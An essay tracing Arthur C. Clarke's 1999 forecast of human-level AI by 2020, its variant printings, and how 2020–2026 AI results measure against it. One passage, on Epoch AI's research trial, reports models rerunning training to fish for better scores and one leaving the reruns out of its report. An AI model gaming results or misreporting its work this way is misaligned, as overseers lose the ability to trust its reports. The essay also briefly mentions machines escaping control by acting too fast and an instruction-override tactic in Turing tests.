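# Arthur C. Clarke's 1999 timeline and its date of 2020 for human-level AI

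## What the timeline says and where it was published

In February 1999 the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke published a dated list of imagined events for the 21st century. One entry for 2020 begins "Artificial Intelligence reaches human level" and continues "From now on there are two intelligent species on Earth." This wording comes from the version that Reader's Digest ran in 2001, as reproduced in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100*. The entry gives no test for human level or account of how the two species get along.

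Clarke came from a farming family in Somerset, worked on radar for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War and lived in Sri Lanka from 1956. Uri's profile for NASA's history office, *Arthur C. Clarke*, ranks him with Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein as the most famous science-fiction writers of the later 20th century. He was known as a forecaster mainly for a technical paper in the October 1945 issue of the magazine Wireless World. Chase (1999), in *Sir Arthur C. Clarke*, recounts that the paper proposed three satellites at a height of 22,300 miles that would together give radio coverage to the whole planet. A satellite at that height above the equator takes one day to orbit the Earth, so it stays above one spot, and engineers later put communications satellites in that orbit. Clarke and the director Stanley Kubrick also wrote the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's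 computer talks with its crew. By 1999 editors and reviewers took his guesses seriously. Robinson (1999), in *Space-age Odysseus*, a review for The Times Higher Education Supplement, wrote that Clarke's non-fiction "must compel respect, if not always agreement", because he had so often been right about the near future.

### Three printings and a video link

The timeline first appeared in a London newspaper, the Sunday Telegraph, on 21 February 1999, under the title "2001 and Beyond". That date comes from the index of Locus, the science fiction trade magazine. Within months Clarke retitled the piece "The Twenty-First Century: A (Very) Brief History" and put it at the end of *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*, a collection of 110 of his articles, speeches and reviews. Kirkus Reviews gives the American edition's publication date as 25 August 1999, and the British edition followed in September.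 In the book, the essay starts on page 534 and runs to about seven pages, followed only by the list of sources and the index. The book's subtitle dates its contents from 1934 to 1998, although this essay is from 1999.

Killheffer (1999) reviewed the book in the magazine Fantasy & Science Fiction together with two new books on machine intelligence, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Hans Moravec's *Robot*.

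The Reader's Digest version of the timeline came out in 2001, with a reworded preamble. Then, on 30 November 2001, Clarke joined a panel at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts by video and telephone from Sri Lanka, and presented his vision of the coming century to about 500 students and teachers. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, was also on the panel and posted the timeline on his website three days later. In his note to it, in *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* (Kurzweil, 2001), he called many of the forecasts about intelligent machines and nanotechnology "insightful", but thought the early ones about energy were at least a decade premature.

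### The rest of the list

In the Reader's Digest text, 29 different years have an entry, and 21 of them, including 2020, fall between 2001 and 2025. Energy is the main subject of the early entries. A commercial device produces power from low-temperature nuclear reactions in 2002, and the last coal mine closes in 2006. After an atomic bomb explodes accidentally in its armoury and devastates a city, the world destroys all its nuclear weapons. Household "quantum generators" then supply unlimited electricity, and by 2016 the megawatt-hour has replaced money. A meteor strikes the north polar ice cap in 2019. Humans land on Mars in 2021, biologists clone imitation dinosaurs in 2023, and in 2024 an indecipherable signal arrives from the center of the Galaxy. The Braincap, a metal helmet that feeds experience directly to the brain, follows in 2025. In 2040 comes the Universal Replicator, a machine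 that makes any object from raw material and so does away with farming, industry and work. In 2050 millions of bored people choose to be frozen so they can see the future. In 2095 a new kind of engine carries explorers toward the nearer stars at almost the speed of light, and the full entry for 2100 is "History begins".

Clarke mixed these predictions with jokes told in the same flat tone. Prince Harry flies in space in 2013. A camera records a 76-metre octopus in the Mariana Trench. On 16 December 2017 Clarke, aged 100, is among the first guests of an orbiting Hilton hotel. The Irish Times' *Sci-fi guru foresees a future of surprises* reports that, in the book, small raptors begin to replace guard dogs after "some unfortunate initial accidents".

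The arrival of a second intelligent species gets only two sentences, while the Braincap gets five. The Reader's Digest text never returns to the second species. The people who land on Mars in 2021, celebrate Sputnik's centenary across the solar system in 2057 and leave for the stars in 2095 are all human.

### The wordings of the 2020 entry

An editor may be partly responsible for the brevity. An article in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, which the science site Hayadan (2000) carries in English, summarized the timeline in May 2000, well before Reader's Digest ran it. In that summary, artificial intelligence reaches the human level in 2020 and then develops faster than natural evolution. The Reader's Digest text doesn't include the claim about faster development.

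The evidence suggests that the 2020 date came from Clarke, not from the Haaretz journalist. The article repeats his remark that optimism about the future can help to bring about what it foresees, which The Irish Times quotes from the introduction to the list in *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds!*. Like the book, the article dates the nuclear accident to 2009. It also has details too odd for a journalist to have made up, such as a freezing facility in Antarctica for millions of bored people in 2050. The journalist very probably worked from the 1999 essay or something close to it. However, the English text is a rough translation from Hebrew that renders the Braincap as the "dome of the brain", so it can show what Clarke meant but not how he phrased it.

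The difference changes what the date means. In the short wording, machines match people in 2020 and the entry ends there, so two species of roughly equal ability could go on living side by side. The added remark about evolution implies that machines match people only briefly before surpassing them. Anyone who knows only the Reader's Digest text will take the entry for a milder claim than the one Clarke seems to have made in 1999.

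The Worcester list has a third wording, which also refers to two intelligent species but describes them as "one biological, and one nonbiological". This description may well have been added by whoever wrote the list up, because other lines show signs of hasty paraphrase. In the other versions, the quantum generators draw on "space energy", by which Clarke meant energy from empty space itself. The Worcester list changes this to "a new form of space-based energy", which suggests that the power comes from orbit. It also spells Halley's Comet with one "l" and has humans visit the comet's return rather than the comet. The description of the two species adds little in any case, since no reader would have thought the second one was biological.

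Yet the Worcester list appears to descend from the older and fuller text, not just from the Reader's Digest version. It dates the destruction of the city to 2009 and the new energy source to 2010, the same years that Future and Cosmos' *The Lesson From Arthur C. Clarke's Predictive Errors* (2014) gives for the 1999 version. Reader's Digest has both events a year earlier. The Worcester dinosaurs also live in a zoo, as they do in the Haaretz summary. In 2095 the first humans set out for star systems "already visited by robots", though no earlier entry mentions sending robots out. A launch in the fuller text would explain this, and intelligent machines would be the natural crew for such a voyage, but the Worcester wording does not connect the robots with the 2020 entry.

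| Entry | Hayadan (Haaretz, May 2000) | Flashbak (Reader's Digest, 2001) | Kurzweil (Worcester, November 2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, 2020 | Reaches human level, then develops faster than natural evolution | Reaches human level; two intelligent species | Reaches human levels; two intelligent species, one of them "nonbiological" |
| Nuclear explosion | 2009, a city in North Korea | 2008, a city in a developing country | 2009, a city in a "third world country" |
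| New energy source | 2010, quantum generators | 2009, quantum generators | 2010, "space-based energy" |
| Dinosaurs, 2023 | Disney opens a zoo; small dinosaurs serve as watchdogs | Cloned from computer-generated DNA | A zoo opens in Florida |
| Journey to the stars, 2095 | Humans leave the solar system | Humans set off for nearby stars | Humans set off for stars that robots have already visited |

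### How retellings changed it

Small errors appeared in accounts of the timeline while the book was still new. Chase, writing in December 1999, put the dinosaurs in 2021, which is the year of the Mars landing. Robinson thought it significant that the closing chapter had no colonies beyond the Earth, but the Haaretz summary lists permanent colonies on the Moon from 2051, whose inhabitants live longer because of the low gravity. Either Robinson missed the line or Clarke added it later.

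Later writers misdated the whole list to 2001. In 2008 the Guardian dated it to December 2001, the month Kurzweil posted the Worcester version. In 2015 Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look By* also dated it to 2001, based on the Reader's Digest printing. The error is minor, since it puts the 2020 prediction nineteen years ahead instead of twenty-one.

Open Culture made a more serious error with the entries themselves. The article groups them under headings such as "by 2020" and "by 2030", but its "by 2020" group ends with the meteor of 2019. Human-level artificial intelligence appears under "by 2030", with the Mars landing and the Braincap. A reader who relied on that summary would have thought Clarke's deadline was ten years later than it was, and in 2021 would have believed the prediction could still come true. The sorting is careless elsewhere too,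 with the celebrations of 2057 placed under "by 2050".

Some dates differ between versions, and these show which text a later writer used. Anderson, in *Best futurists ever*, lists AI at "human level" in 2020 among Clarke's "more outlandish later foretellings" and does not name the work it comes from. But he dates the scrapping of the world's nuclear weapons to 2008 and the end of professional criminals, through electronic monitoring, to 2009, as in the Reader's Digest version. The blog Future and Cosmos gives 2009 and 2010, so it follows the 1999 text, although it gives the newspaper article the title that Clarke used only for the book.

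Almost all of these writers call the entries predictions. EBSCO's library reference entry *Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds! by Arthur C. Clarke* describes the essay as an attempt to prophesy the century's technology, although Clarke opened it by denying that anyone can predict the future.

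## Whether the 2020 entry was a prediction, and what it rested on

Clarke repeated that denial in one form or another for almost forty years. In the introduction to the timeline, which Chase quotes, he wrote that he had always resisted attempts to label him a prophet, and that his non-fiction was meant "to outline possible futures". A forecast is a bigger commitment than a possible future, because it names an event and a date and is wrong if the event hasn't happened by then. People also put dates on goals, to give others something to aim at, and on jokes. Clarke mixed all of these in the timeline without marking which was which.

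### What Clarke said about the list

In the preamble to the 2001 version, which Flashbak reproduces, Clarke wrote that some of the events, mainly space missions, were already scheduled. He believed that all the others "could happen", and he hoped that several would not. Read this way, the 2020 entry describes only a possibility, which makes it very hard to prove wrong. Even if machines took until 2050 to reach human level, it could still be true that they might have reached it in 2020.

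But in the same preamble he judged his earlier dates by the year. He wrote that in 1971 he had "predicted" the first Mars landing for 1994, which was far too early, and that in 1951 he had suggested a Moon mission in 1978, which was almost a decade too late. He ended by telling readers to check him for accuracy on 31 December 2100, when he would have been 183. The invitation is a joke, but it makes sense only if the entries are forecasts of some kind, because nobody can check a mere possibility for accuracy. They would be loose forecasts, since a reader in 2100 would probably still count an entry as correct if the event had come fifteen years late.

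Clarke chose the timeline's years in different ways, so the exact years don't settle whether the 2020 entry was a prediction. Some are the dates of known events, such as Sputnik's centenary in 2057 and the return of Halley's Comet in 2061. He put himself in the orbiting hotel in 2017 because he would turn 100 that year. At least one year looks like a real estimate. In a 1995 interview, which Mesirow (2013) published as *Science Fiction and Prophecy*, Clarke thought people should be on Mars by about the 2020s, and the timeline has them landing in 2021. The date for artificial intelligence could also be an estimate, or just a round number. It doesn't read like a joke. Chase's examples of the "funnies" in the list are Prince Harry, the Braincap and the dinosaurs, and he doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

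The Haaretz journalist, in an article carried by Hayadan, suggested treating Clarke's dates as goals, even where success was doubtful. Clarke gave this reading some support when he wrote that optimism "may help to create a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted in The Irish Times). His fiction had already had this kind of effect on at least one researcher. Chris Langton, who headed the artificial life project at the Santa Fe Institute, told the Los Angeles Times in *2001 Is Near, but 'Hal' Is Not* (1997) that he took up AI research soon after seeing *2001*. Still, the idea that the dates were goals seems to be the journalist's own, since Clarke doesn't urge anyone to do anything in the 2020 entry and never identified the entries he hoped would fail.

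"Possible future" is the best label for the 2020 date, but Clarke was more confident that human-level AI would eventually arrive. When Mesirow asked whether anyone would create an artificial intelligence like HAL, the spaceship's computer in *2001*, Clarke replied that he didn't think there was any question of it. He had been arguing this since the early 1960s.

### His argument for intelligent machines

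Clarke made the case at length in "The Obsolescence of Man", a chapter of *Profiles of the Future* (1962), his book on the limits of technology. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) reproduces much of the 1999 edition. Clarke begins with evolution, arguing that using tools gave our ancestors reason to walk upright and become good with their hands, so in a sense tools invented humans. The computer, a tool humans have now invented, changes much faster than any species does, and he expects it to succeed humans.

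Clarke then addressed the objection that no machine can be more intelligent than its designers. He relied on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, who held that machines can and do overcome some of their designers' limitations. Wiener added that a machine might act so quickly that human criticism would come too late. Clarke concluded that even a machine less intelligent than its makers could escape their control by acting too fast for them.

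The next step, about hardware, is the only one with numbers. Clarke put the brain at about ten billion neurons in a tenth of a cubic foot. Electronic engineers could fit up to a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot in the 1950s, around a million in the 1960s and about a hundred million in the 1970s. The 1970s figure was still only a thousandth of the brain's density. But the mathematician John von Neumann had calculated that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones, so Clarke thought that a computer as powerful as a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox.

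Component density rose a thousandfold in two decades, and at the same pace engineers would have achieved the further thousandfold increase needed to match the brain in the 1990s. Clarke didn't do this calculation in the chapter, and it wouldn't have given him 2020. It also leaves out the harder problem of how to arrange the components so that they think.

Clarke made a different argument in *The Mind of the Machine*, a 1968 essay in Playboy. He argued that the brain is itself a machine. Even if it differs in some basic way from anything nonliving, he thought another kind of machine could still do the same work, just as aeroplanes fly better than birds though they are made of quite different materials. His test for whether a machine was thinking was the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with an unseen partner and must tell whether it is a machine or a person. He wanted the conversation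 to last for hours and range over any subject, and he thought the machines of 1968 were nowhere near passing.

Once machines did pass, Clarke saw no reason for them to stop there. He quoted Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence at MIT, who thought it unreasonable to expect machines to become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Clarke expected machines to improve themselves, with each new generation of computers taking perhaps only a few months. He thought intelligent machines would soon give way to ultraintelligent ones, far beyond any human in intellect.

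The argument is decent, though its last step is weaker than the others. People had not found it easy to build a mind better than their own, so a machine that had only just caught up with them might find it hard too. None of the steps includes a date, so a reader could accept every premise in both essays and expect intelligent machines in 1990 or in 2300. Minsky, in the passage that Clarke quoted, found it hard to say how close the threshold was.

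In the introduction to *Profiles*, Clarke wrote, "My only concern is with what, not with when". He kept the sentence when he revised the introduction for the 1999 edition. That edition's new foreword is from April 1999, two months after the Sunday Telegraph published his list of dated events covering a hundred years.

### The dates he gave before 1999

He had never really kept to the rule. *Profiles* itself ends with a chart of future inventions, arranged by date. A member of the Pilots of America forum, tinerj, copied out some of its entries, including artificial intelligence in 2000, robots in 2020 and machine intelligence that "exceeds ours" in 2080. Stuart Nathan, in The Engineer's *We are on a road to somewhere*, says the chart has artificial intelligence starting by the late 1990s. The two accounts also give different dates for a global library, 2010 in one and 2005 in the other, so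 the years are probably accurate only to within about five years.

Neither account has an entry for human-level AI. If the artificial intelligence of 2000 was only a beginning, Clarke expected machines to reach human level within the next eighty years. The year 2020 is only one of the eighty in that range. The eighty-year gap is also hard to reconcile with the 1968 essay, in which he expected machines to go from intelligent to ultraintelligent within a few short computer generations.

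On 21 September 1964, the BBC science series Horizon broadcast "The Knowledge Explosion", in which Clarke described the world of about the year 2000, according to Giant Freakin Robot's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicted The Future From 1964, And Did Pretty Well*. He said in the programme that machines would eventually out-think their makers. Fortune (2024) quotes his opening warning that if his forecasts sounded reasonable, he would have failed completely. He was more worried about being too timid then than in 1999, when he warned that his forecasts might soon look absurd.

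HAL appeared four years later. According to Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, HAL in the novel of *2001* can reproduce "most of the activities of the human brain", much faster and more reliably, and converses in perfect idiomatic English. That is at least human level by most tests, and arguably well beyond it. Stork (1997), in *HAL's Legacy*, quotes the line in which HAL says it became operational on 12 January 1997. In the film, the year is 1992. The Los Angeles Times attributed the difference to an apparent misreading of the script, but Clarke later wrote that even 1992 had "seemed a reasonable date" while he and Kubrick were working on it.

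The novel *2001* doesn't count as a forecast, and Clarke reminded its readers that it was only fiction. He made his clearest forecast about two years later, in an article for a magazine at the California Institute of Technology. He wrote that two developments would make any discussion of the future meaningless: contact with intelligent aliens and the building of ultraintelligent machines. Both would happen, "but nobody knows when". A few lines later he wrote of the machines, "This will probably happen by the year 2001." The two statements are compatible, since a person can think something is likely to happen by a deadline without knowing the year. Clarke named an event and a deadline and said the event would probably happen by then, so this was a proper forecast, though it turned out to be wrong.

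| Clarke's work | Stage of machine intelligence | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Chart in *Profiles of the Future*, 1962 | Artificial intelligence | About 2000 |
| The same chart | Machines exceed people | 2080 |
| *2001*, the novel, 1968 | HAL becomes operational | 1997 |
| Caltech article, about 1970 | Ultraintelligent machines | Probably by 2001 |
| The timeline, 1999 | Human level | 2020 |

Apart from 2080, each date was between twenty and forty years away when Clarke gave it. He was cautious by the standards of the time. According to Scientific American, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1965 that machines could do any human work by 1985. Minsky told Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

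In a postscript to "The Obsolescence of Man" in the 1999 edition, which Arsov also reproduces, Clarke admitted that a computer like HAL had proved far harder to create than any of the enthusiasts had imagined, and that some of their predictions were now embarrassing to read. When the Los Angeles Times asked him about HAL in January 1997, he replied, "Some things take much longer than others." He added that the tentative title of his next book, "Greetings, Carbon-Based Bipeds", should indicate what he expected. That book ends with the timeline, and its title may therefore come from a joke about nonhuman minds.

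The same newspaper article contains a remark very like the 2020 entry. Robert Epstein, a scientist who had run an annual Turing test contest, said he was "quite certain there will eventually be two intelligent species on the planet", though unlike Clarke he gave no year. Clarke may have picked up the phrase there, or the idea may already have been common.

### Two books that gave reasons for their dates

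In 1999 a writer could give reasons for a specific date for human-level AI, as both books that Killheffer reviewed alongside Clarke's did. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil expected a computer with the full capacity of a human brain to cost $1,000 by 2019. He allowed ten more years for scientists to work out how the brain is organised, with the help of better scanners, and so expected the first machine with full human mental abilities in 2029. He based the hardware estimate on the steady growth of computing power. In *Turing's Prophecy*, Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the regular doubling in what computer chips can do, as one case of a wider law under which all technology speeds up.

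Readers can dispute the individual steps in Kurzweil's forecast. Killheffer was willing to bet on the $1,000 computer but doubted that the study of the brain would advance as fast as the chips. Readers could also check Kurzweil's curve against the price of computing in 2005 or 2010. Clarke's entry has no intermediate steps, so nobody could tell before 2020 whether it was behind schedule.

Kurzweil's method is less exact than it looks. In the same month of 1997, *Arthur C Clarke's brainchild* (Joseph, 1997) reported Kurzweil's date for a computer with the raw speed of the brain as about 2020, while the Los Angeles Times reported it as 2030. The date depends heavily on how much computing one thinks a brain does, which nobody knew, but it is at least clear that this is the number to dispute.

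According to Killheffer, the roboticist Moravec wrote in *Robot* that human-level machines would not arrive until 2050, largely because he believed they would have to move around and handle objects as people do, as well as think. He expected them to develop gradually from a series of robots, such as house cleaners and driverless cars, each useful enough to justify its cost. Scientific American reported that at a conference in October 2000 he still expected robots in the home by 2010. Killheffer wondered whether a career in robotics had given Moravec tunnel vision, but he found this gradual path easier to believe than Kurzweil's.

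Moravec adds a definition of what the machine must do. His date is two decades later than Kurzweil's mainly because he requires more of the machine, so the two could agree about the speed of progress and still disagree about the year. Clarke set no test in the timeline, so it is impossible to say whether he was more optimistic than either of them or had an easier standard in mind.

His year matches the one that Joseph reported for Kurzweil's brain-speed computer, but there is no evidence that he took it from there. He could easily have seen the estimate, since it appeared in *HAL's Legacy*, a book of essays about his own creation. If he did use it, he turned a date for fast hardware into a date for intelligence and dropped the years that Kurzweil had allowed for understanding the brain. He later gave a different reason for choosing 2020.

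### Twenty years away

In early December 2001, a few days after the Worcester panel, Clarke spoke by audio link to a computing conference in Auckland. According to Griffin's Gadgets (2006), the audience hesitated to ask questions, so Griffin, a reporter, took the microphone and interviewed him. Clarke told Griffin that "we're closer to artificial stupidity at the moment". He added that artificial intelligence had been "20 years away for the last 50 years", and that 2020 was therefore "a reasonable date".

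This is the only reason Clarke is known to have given for 2020, and it is a joke about other people's forecasts. It also undermines the date, because if artificial intelligence is always twenty years away, then in 2020 it will be due in 2040. He made the remark almost three years after the timeline first appeared, so it may not be how he chose the year, although adding twenty years to 1999 gives 2019, which is close.

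The one sign of progress Clarke mentioned in the interview was voice recognition, which had improved much faster than he expected and which he now used in his office. But he didn't connect it with the 2020 date, and dictation software is far from human-level AI like HAL.

Clarke gave the year 2020 in the Sunday Telegraph, in Reader's Digest, at Worcester and in Auckland. The Auckland interview appears to be the last time he gave a date for human-level AI. He died in March 2008.

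## What "human level" means and how the 2020 date resolved

Clarke didn't specify a test in his 2020 entry, so whether the prediction came true depends on what a machine has to do to count as human level. On the conversation reading, it has to pass the Turing test. On the breadth reading, it has to match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, such as exams, proofs and unfamiliar puzzles, whether or not it sounds human. On the work reading, it has to do a skilled person's open-ended work unaided, including deciding what to do next when nobody has written out the steps.

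A machine can satisfy one of these criteria and fail the others. HAL satisfies all of them, so if Clarke had HAL in mind, the 2020 entry sets a very high standard. The hours-long Turing test in his 1968 essay is a lower standard, though a machine would still need broad abilities to pass it.

### Machines at the end of 2020

The best-known Turing test contest, the Loebner Prize, closed in 2020. Programs had tried to fool its expert judges every year. According to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the organisers awarded smaller prizes but never the grand prize, which they kept for a program that passed robustly. The organisers of a different contest had announced a pass in 2014, when a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of its 30 judges. They took their pass mark from Alan Turing's 1950 forecast that machines would fool 30% of judges by about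 2000, but Turing meant that number as a guess about progress, not as a definition of success.

The leading language model of 2020 was GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described that May in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It could take on a new task after seeing a few examples, with no further training. People asked whether GPT-3 or a person had written a short news article were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, but they couldn't question the writer. GPT-3 lost coherence and contradicted itself over longer passages, and it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

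In September 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and tested GPT-3 on it. The model got 43.9% right. Guessing gives 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts answering in their own fields would get 89.8%, so GPT-3 was a little under a third of the way from guessing to expert performance. Paid online workers with no special training averaged 34.5%. Clarke's date therefore came true if "human level" means an ordinary person's exam score, but that would be a strange use of the phrase. An ordinary person who fails a law exam can still follow a film, or learn a card game in an afternoon and remember it the next week, and GPT-3 could do neither.

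The most impressive result of the year came from a system built for a single task. In November, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins from their chemical sequences, with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. Scientists in the field regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. AlphaFold 2 was superhuman at this task, since no person can work out protein shapes that accurately by thought.

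If "human level" means being able to do the work people do, the machines of 2020 were nowhere near it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later estimated how long a task each generation of language models could handle, measured by the time a person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its paper, gives a figure of about ten seconds for GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

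The 2020 date fails on all three readings of "human level". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who grades his own technology forecasts every New Year's Day, called 2020 "not actually a year of any surprises" (Brooks, 2021). He is a habitual sceptic, and AlphaFold 2 surprised many biologists, but he would almost certainly have noticed if AI had become a second intelligent species.

Anderson lists the entry among Clarke's misses, but he seems to have done so before 2020 ended, which would make his verdict a correct forecast. His article is undated but mentions an inquiry of November 2018. He also treats working from home as a failed prediction because companies had turned against it, which hardly anyone would have written after the spring of 2020. He apparently judged another entry early too, counting the cloned dinosaurs of 2023 as a miss.

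### The Turing test since 2020

GPT-4 passed an easier form of the test first. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge talked to a single partner, either a person or a machine, and took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time. In that format, a judge can answer "person" whoever the partner is. Turing's original design is stricter because the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person.

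Jones and Bergen used the stricter design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a program on a split screen for five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, they should pick the program half the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, so they found GPT-4.5 more convincing than the real people. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, which is good evidence that they weren't just guessing.

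The researchers had to tell both models to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who used slang, typed very short replies and didn't know much about the world. Without these instructions, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. Jones and Bergen don't think this matters much, since engineers could train a model to behave that way permanently. They are probably right that the machine passed. But GPT-4.5 passed partly by concealing what it knew, which makes the result weak evidence of intelligence. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. Most made small talk, and ignorance was one of the more reliable signs that a partner was human. Jones and Bergen themselves describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not directly of intelligence.

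The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, far less than the hours of questioning Clarke wanted. An interrogator with a whole afternoon could teach both partners something new and come back to it later. They would also have more time to try the two tactics that worked best in the experiment, making bizarre remarks and ordering the partner to ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen expect that longer tests might be more demanding, so the 2025 result settles the conversation reading for short tests but not for the long test Clarke had in mind.

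### Breadth in 2026

In February 2026 four academics, two of them philosophers, argued in a *Nature* comment that machines had already reached human-level intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They cite the Turing test result, a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, theorems that models proved with leading mathematicians, scientific hypotheses that later experiments confirmed, and solutions to problems from doctoral exams. Part of this evidence also appears in Briefly's piece of the same title.

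The argument, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, depends on "fair comparisons". We still consider a good chemist intelligent if she can't speak Mandarin or play the violin, so a machine shouldn't have to do everything either. Its conclusion is that, by this standard, "we are no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", which is very close to what Clarke's entry says.

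A few months earlier, Hendrycks had tried to replace such judgements with a score. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), he and a large group of colleagues defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their score gave equal weight to ten broad abilities from a psychological model of human intelligence. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics and in reading and writing, but scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which a person would need to learn a job.

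Those scores are now more than a year old, and newer results suggest that the gaps are closing quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. People could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The later scores support the case that Chen and colleagues made, but the launch scores suggest that it was premature, because they came a month after the comment appeared.

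*Turing cycles* (2026), a reply to the comment, objects to its shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A machine might be generally intelligent, able to cope with many kinds of problem, without being as good as a person at all of them. The reply's larger objection is that the question itself is a bad one. That is a reasonable philosophical view, but it doesn't help assess Clarke's prediction, which gave a specific date.

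Another objection concerns how language models work rather than how they score. Engineers know that the language models they built work by predicting text, but nobody fully understands how a human mind works, so equal answers may not come from equal intelligence. This may be a good reason to doubt that machines think as people do, but Clarke would not have accepted it as a reason to deny that they had reached human level, because the test he chose depended only on what the machine said.

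Chen and colleagues now have the better case under the breadth reading as worded. That reading requires a wide range of tasks, not all of them, and by late 2026 models matched or beat most people on a very wide range. Someone who thinks human-level AI must have no deep gaps in its abilities can still reasonably say it doesn't exist yet.

### Open-ended work in 2026

If "human level" means being able to do the work people do, the closest thing to a measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Because task length is the time a person needs, the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how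 long the model can keep working, and the model may need only a fraction of that time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same coding and optimisation tasks.

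The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

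Even a reliable 27 hours would not mean that a model could do three days of somebody's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people METR times start without any background on the project, so they are more like new hires than experienced employees. Most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score, and METR found that models did worse as tasks got messier.

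For its November update, METR added some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and the METR researchers who marked them found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding trial, in which the research group Epoch AI tested models on a whole research project. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model, and gave each 3,000 hours on graphics processors. It compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method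 was much slower, and adjusting for speed reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

This is a hard test. Epoch AI chose a paper that had already succeeded, and many skilled researchers with the same equipment would presumably have failed to match it. The models' reports count against them more than their failure to match the paper. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described the reruns in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. If a person has to check every result, the models aren't doing the work unaided. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also couldn't match the human paper's results, even though it was probably in their training data.

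Results for ordinary office work are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

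METR was more tentative about Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it examined in September. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research but said it was uncertain, whereas AI systems in 2020 clearly could not do so.

People who say that machines have reached human level and people who deny it agree on most of these results but disagree about which ones should count. An Olympiad medal is excellent evidence of breadth, but somebody else chose the problem and already knew how to mark the answer. In a job, much of the difficulty lies in choosing the problem and noticing when an answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues ask whether a machine does enough to earn a description that everyone already gives to people, while Epoch AI asks whether it could replace a person. In late 2026, the answers are probably yes to the first question and no to the second.

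### How late Clarke was

Counting from the last day of 2020, the errors are as follows.

| What "human level" requires | When machines got there | How late |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes of text, one partner at a time | May 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Five minutes of text, in direct competition with a person | March 2025 | About 4¼ years |
| Hours of conversation on any subject, as in Clarke's 1968 essay | Not settled | No figure yet |
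| A wide range of intellectual tasks | During 2026 | 5 to 6 years |
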